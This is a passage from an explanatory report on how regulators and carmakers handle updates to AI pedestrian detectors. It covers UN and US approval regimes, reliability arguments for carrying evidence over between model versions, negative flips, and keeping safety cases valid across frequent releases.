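Regulators are still discussing how large a change should require the approval authority's involvement again. In May 2026, the working group on automated driving put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and explicit links from monitoring results to corrective action and review of the approval. Such links could let a cluster of failures to detect pedestrians reopen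 an approval, even if the manufacturer had judged the update harmless. WP.29 may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Japan has also asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Retraining such a model can alter the entire driving task, whereas retraining a separate detector leaves the planning and braking software unchanged. Assessors therefore have little basis for treating an update to an end-to-end model as affecting only one function.

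### Re-approval or an audited AI process

In June 2024, WP.29 adopted *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a non-binding document that covers AI updates. The working party GRVA had first submitted it as a draft resolution, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), then replaced the word "resolution" with "guidance document" to reflect the text's level of maturity. Under this guidance, software updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Whether the night update falls under this restriction depends on what counts as significant, because the update is meant to change how emergency braking performs but leaves the function's purpose and operating speeds alone.

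According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Dutch presentation of 22 October 2026 proposes another route, an audited AI management system covering data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring in use. It would operate alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates, and draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. Regulators would then not need AI test procedures for each product or have to re-approve model updates.

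The main drawback of re-approval is delay. A fleet driving ten million kilometres a month on unlit roads would have about thirty dangerous misses in that time at the miss rate in the earlier field-risk example. If the new version halves the rate, each month of delay means about fifteen dangerous misses that the update would have prevented. Makers might also combine improvements into one large release to avoid repeated applications, which would make the release harder to assess.

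Renewed certification gives an outside body a chance to catch a faulty model before it reaches every car in the fleet. An audit examines the process, but a maker can follow a good process and still release a bad network, for instance because its test images include too few children. With a three-year certificate, dozens of model versions could reach the road between full assessments. The authority would then depend largely on reports from the field, which come after the new version has put people at risk.

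However, the value of that check depends on the quality of the authority's tests. Ten more runs with the same dummy would cause delay and catch only gross failures. Re-approval would be worthwhile if the authority tested the new version on scenes the maker had not seen. The Dutch approach would be safer if auditors examined the evidence for individual releases as well as the procedures. As summarised, the Dutch proposal is persuasive for frequent, narrow improvements like the night update, but it is a poor fit for updates that add functions, because the original approval did not cover those functions.

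The proposal also depends on authorities trusting one another's audits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that when GRVA discussed certificates for existing management systems in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition, while industry representatives described situations that might need it. If each country insisted on its own AI audit, the scheme would lose some of its advantage over re-approval.

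The industry's position is only partly clear. OICA, the international association of carmakers, supported giving the AI document official status, first as a resolution and later as guidance. This is weak evidence that it could accept the clause on renewed certification for significant changes, since it supported the document as a whole. In February 2026, OICA doubted the value of adding RXSWIN provisions to each UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). Carmakers may like the prospect of fewer re-approvals under the Dutch scheme but dislike having another audited management system.

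### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. They don't need type approval before selling a car or an approval extension before updating it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards, and a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it and recall the affected cars, even if the repair is another over-the-air update.

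In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars (NHTSA recall 21V-846) because a software update had caused a defect, which another update repaired. Tesla had sent a test version of its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance software to a limited group of customers. Within about a day, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two onboard chips, which made the neural networks for video run less consistently. It halted the release and sent a corrected version within days. It knew of no crashes or injuries from the defect.

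The American system allowed a quick repair because Tesla did not have to wait for an authority, but customers discovered the fault on public roads. Under Regulation No. 156, Tesla would have had to record that the update had passed verification and assess its effect on emergency braking before releasing the update. These steps might not have exposed a fault that Tesla's own testing had missed. An extension test might also have missed the fault if it did not appear during a short track run.

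GTR No. 26 does not by itself change this system. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its national process for incorporating some or all of a global regulation, and can give notice if it decides it cannot. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters cover safety cases and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

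## Keeping a safety case valid across model versions

Under UN rules an authority may check the night update before release, and in the United States a regulator may investigate it afterwards. Either way, the carmaker needs a safety case that holds for cars running the new detector. Most of the car has not changed, so rewriting the whole case would waste effort. The carmaker has to work out which claims, assumptions and evidence from version 1 are still valid for version 2.

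| Evidence or assumption from version 1 | Does it support version 2? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the brake actuator and camera housing | Yes, because the parts are the same |
| Hazard analysis of emergency braking | Yes, if the function's purpose and operating conditions stay the same |
| Assumption that one pedestrian in ten appears at night | Yes, if recent field data agree |
| The detector's results on verification images | No, but engineers can run version 2 on the same images if nobody has trained on them |
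| Tests of a safety monitor working with the detector | Only partly, because version 2 may fail in different situations |
| Kilometres driven without a dangerous miss | Only with a further argument about how the two versions compare |

An impact analysis under ISO 26262 can settle the first few rows. The last two are much harder.

### How much the old mileage counts

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the maker needs enough failure-free hours that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 3 × 10⁷ hours, which a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate in 300 days.

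If the maker releases a new version every month and restarts the count of hours each time, no version collects more than about three million hours. That supports a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times worse than the target, however many years the fleet drives. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that miles driven or simulated before a model update may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* extends the warning to new equipment and new operating areas.

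Discarding the old record entirely also seems wrong when the new version is a modest revision of a detector with years of safe use. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor may claim about a new system that is probably better than the old one. Regulators often reason this way. Under one American procedure, for example, a medical device maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

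Their method is Bayesian. The assessor starts with a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing the test results) and updates it as results come in. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so they state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. It assumes that both systems do the same job in the same environment, that the tests represent real use, and that the new system passes them all. It also assumes that the tests are independent, though *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that this assumption is unnecessary.

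Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. For the detector, a demand would be an encounter with a pedestrian. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to just over 0.1%. More tests can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has expressed no belief that the old system is any better than one failure in 1,000. The assessor could get below this limit by giving some probability to the old system being perfect. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a power station, but it is hard to justify for a detector already known to miss pedestrians.

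Littlewood and colleagues also found that even an assessor who is certain the new system is better should not use the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new one, because the result can be too optimistic. Suppose the old system fails either once in 10 demands or once in 10,000, with equal probability. The redesign improves the bad case to one failure in 1,000 and leaves the good case alone. After 1,000 clean tests, an assessor using the old prior would expect about one failure in 10,000, because a system that fails once in 10 demands would almost certainly have failed a test. But a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing all those tests, so the correct expectation is about 3.6 failures in 10,000.

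Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, applied the approach to self-driving cars under a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement". The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one whatever the old one's true failure probability. If the old version has a very long clean record and the new one has completed n clean trips, confidence that the new version meets a required failure probability p is at least

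φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is a stricter failure probability that the assessor already had some confidence each version would meet. With no trips by the new version, the formula gives φ. A maker who is 90% sure of the improvement therefore starts with 90% confidence. If p is one in 10,000 and ε one in 100,000, about 8,300 clean trips raise this to 95%, compared with about 30,000 under the 3/λ rule.

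The saving depends on justifying φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the system fails only in some of the situations where it failed before. Retraining does not guarantee this. A carmaker could estimate φ from its own history, but if 2 of its last 20 retrained versions had turned out worse, an estimate of 90% would be a guess based on little data. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind this work wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on one's confidence before seeing safe operation. For the night update, old mileage is useful supporting evidence, but it cannot replace tests of the new detector.

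### Why a better average is not enough

An updated detector can miss pedestrians that the old version found, even if its overall miss rate is the same or lower. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 80. If the old detector found 50 of those 80, the update fixed 70 misses and introduced 50. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the size of the test set, here 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

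It also matters who those 50 people are. If the test set includes 500 children, of whom the old detector missed 5 and the new one misses 25, the miss rate for children has risen from 1% to 5% even though the overall rate has fallen. Koopman (2023), who researches self-driving car safety, describes an extreme version in which automated cars halve road deaths but every remaining victim is a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen argue that developers should avoid transferring risk in this way even when total risk falls.

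A release rule could limit negative flips within each group of pedestrians and require engineers to examine every flip involving a pedestrian close to the vehicle. This would be more workable than banning all negative flips, which would block almost any retraining and leave the 70 newly detected people at risk. Even if the new detector produced no negative flips among the 500 children in the test set, the true flip rate for children could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

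### Reusing parts of the argument

A modular safety case divides the argument into parts that rely on stated properties of one another. After the night update, engineers would redo the part about the detector, check whether the properties other parts rely on still hold, and keep the rest.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the development, release and approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW identifies hazardous scenarios, designs redundancy into the system and measures the uncertainties in each scenario. It then combines these measurements in a simulation to estimate the remaining risk. BMW requires an acceptable risk and a positive risk balance, which broadly means less harm than human drivers would cause. It uses this process instead of building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by road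 testing alone, which the paper calls the "Approval Trap".

In a simplified example from the paper, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

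For the night update, this method would let the maker collect new encounters for the camera and reuse the lidar and radar results. But it relies on the sensors failing independently, which they may not do after the update. Suppose the lidar misses two pedestrians in 1,000, and the retrained camera misses a tenth of those. Both sensors would then miss the same pedestrian in about two encounters in 10,000, eighteen times the calculated rate for the whole system. This could happen even if the camera's own miss rate improved, so the maker has to test the sensors together again.

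In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found a related problem in a driving simulator. They paired a neural network that drove the car with a fixed, lidar-based monitor that could apply the brakes. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, first alone and then with the monitor active in the last two seconds before each crash.

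In the worst case, with twice the usual number of other vehicles, further training cut the network's own crash rate by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. But the monitor's coverage, the share of those crashes it prevented, fell from 75% to 60%, so the crash rate of the complete car rose by 18%, from about 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre. The network had learned to avoid many crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, which left a larger share that the monitor could not prevent. Across all traffic conditions, an engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174.

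The simulated car was far less safe than any product, and Terrosi and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in real cars. But one counterexample still refutes an argument that assumes it cannot happen. With a modular safety case, the maker can keep the evidence that the monitor's code and hardware work as designed, but should measure the monitor's coverage again with every new network.

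### Tying claims to live evidence

A dynamic safety case links claims to data that keep arriving after release, so engineers can see when a claim is no longer supported. This would make the periodic re-evaluation in clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 closer to continuous.

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, provides a structure for such an argument. As Chen and colleagues explain, it adds explicit counterarguments, called defeaters, to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. For the night update, a defeater might be "the new version misses daytime pedestrians the old one detected". The engineers must answer it with evidence, such as a count of negative flips, or openly accept the remaining risk. Assurance 2.0 also limits arguments to five kinds of step: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent or more useful one, splitting it into smaller claims, supporting it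 by calculation, and bringing in evidence.

At the next retraining, the maker can reuse the structure and the list of defeaters, but has to renew the evidence that depends on the network. Doubts missing from that list will still go unanswered. Chen and colleagues also find that Assurance 2.0 is hard to use for continuous assurance without automation, since people build and maintain most safety cases by hand. They propose spreadsheet templates that software could turn into diagrams. These would save drafting time, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Live data also need to be labelled with the model version, because a year of good results from the old detector could otherwise hide a bad first week for the new one.

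A safety performance indicator is a metric for monitoring a claim in the safety case. Crossing its threshold suggests that the claim may be false. Koopman and Wagner point out that a single incident does not necessarily invalidate a safety case, because the case may allow for one such event in 100 million. The maker therefore has to look for a trend across the fleet.

Trends appear sooner when the event is more common. If a claim allows ten dangerous misses a month, an alarm set at sixteen would go off by chance in about one month in twenty. If a new version doubled the true rate, the same alarm would detect the change within a month about 84% of the time. At the rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, however, the expected number of events across the fleet of 100,000 cars would be only 0.3 a month. An alarm set at two events would detect a doubling within a month only 12% of the time, and the next model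 version might be released before there was enough evidence to detect the change.

Developers therefore look for leading indicators, which record more frequent warning signs such as near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a study of such indicators in October 2026 that used SHRP2, a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Indicators were scored on how well they distinguished crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve. This is the probability that an indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

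These are good scores for recognising danger, but they do not show that the indicators can be used to identify the safer of two model versions. SHRP2 recorded human drivers, who do not all change at once as a fleet does after an update. A new version might follow other cars more closely but react faster, so its headway would look worse without any rise in crashes. Distance to the car ahead also does not measure whether the detector has missed a pedestrian. To test the indicators for updates, researchers would need to run two versions on similar roads in the same period and check whether the one with worse indicators later had more crashes.

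If the detector became part of an automated driving system, these indicators could also support the safety case and monitoring that the new UN rules require. The maker can reuse the indicators and their thresholds across versions if the claims stay the same, but must collect new readings for each version.

### Safety cases and frequent releases in practice

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, examines how ISO/PAS 8800 fits continuous integration and delivery, in which teams build, test and release software in small, frequent steps. It draws on interviews with twelve people about current practice, then with six others about possible improvements. The participants included safety engineers, researchers and people in business development.

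Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found no formal application of ISO/PAS 8800 in their participants' organisations, though some participants knew the standard. Problems with compliance arose throughout development. One participant said, "You can't really comply safety case for these thousands of updates", and added that auditors usually understand this and accept evidence that a team is doing some of the work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also cite earlier research in which it took upwards of two weeks to update a safety case for a single bug fix. At that pace, a team releasing every month would spend about half its time between releases on the safety case.

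The sample was small and mostly Swedish, and the study relied on participants' accounts, without observing development or inspecting safety cases. Few participants had used ISO/PAS 8800, so many answers drew on experience with ISO 26262, which may not carry over to machine learning. The second round covered five clauses of the specification, including the one on assurance arguments but not clause 14, where retraining appears. The study is therefore better evidence that frequent releases make safety cases in general harder to maintain than that carmakers mishandle retrained models.

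Some developers already treat release decisions as recurring work. In an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the robotaxi company Waymo describes ongoing assessments of risk and readiness, for example when it enters a new city or adds a new vehicle platform. A retrained detector would also need these assessments, even if the city and vehicle stayed the same.

Participants in the Chalmers study hoped that AI tools could take over some of this work. One said that safety evidence is scattered and that people collect it by hand. All six participants in the second round wanted people to stay involved, and one worried that a hazard analysis written by AI could read well and still be technically wrong. For a retrained detector, software could safely rerun the tests, list the negative flips and mark the claims that depend on them. An engineer would still have to decide whether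 detecting 70 pedestrians that the old version missed justifies missing 50 that it detected.
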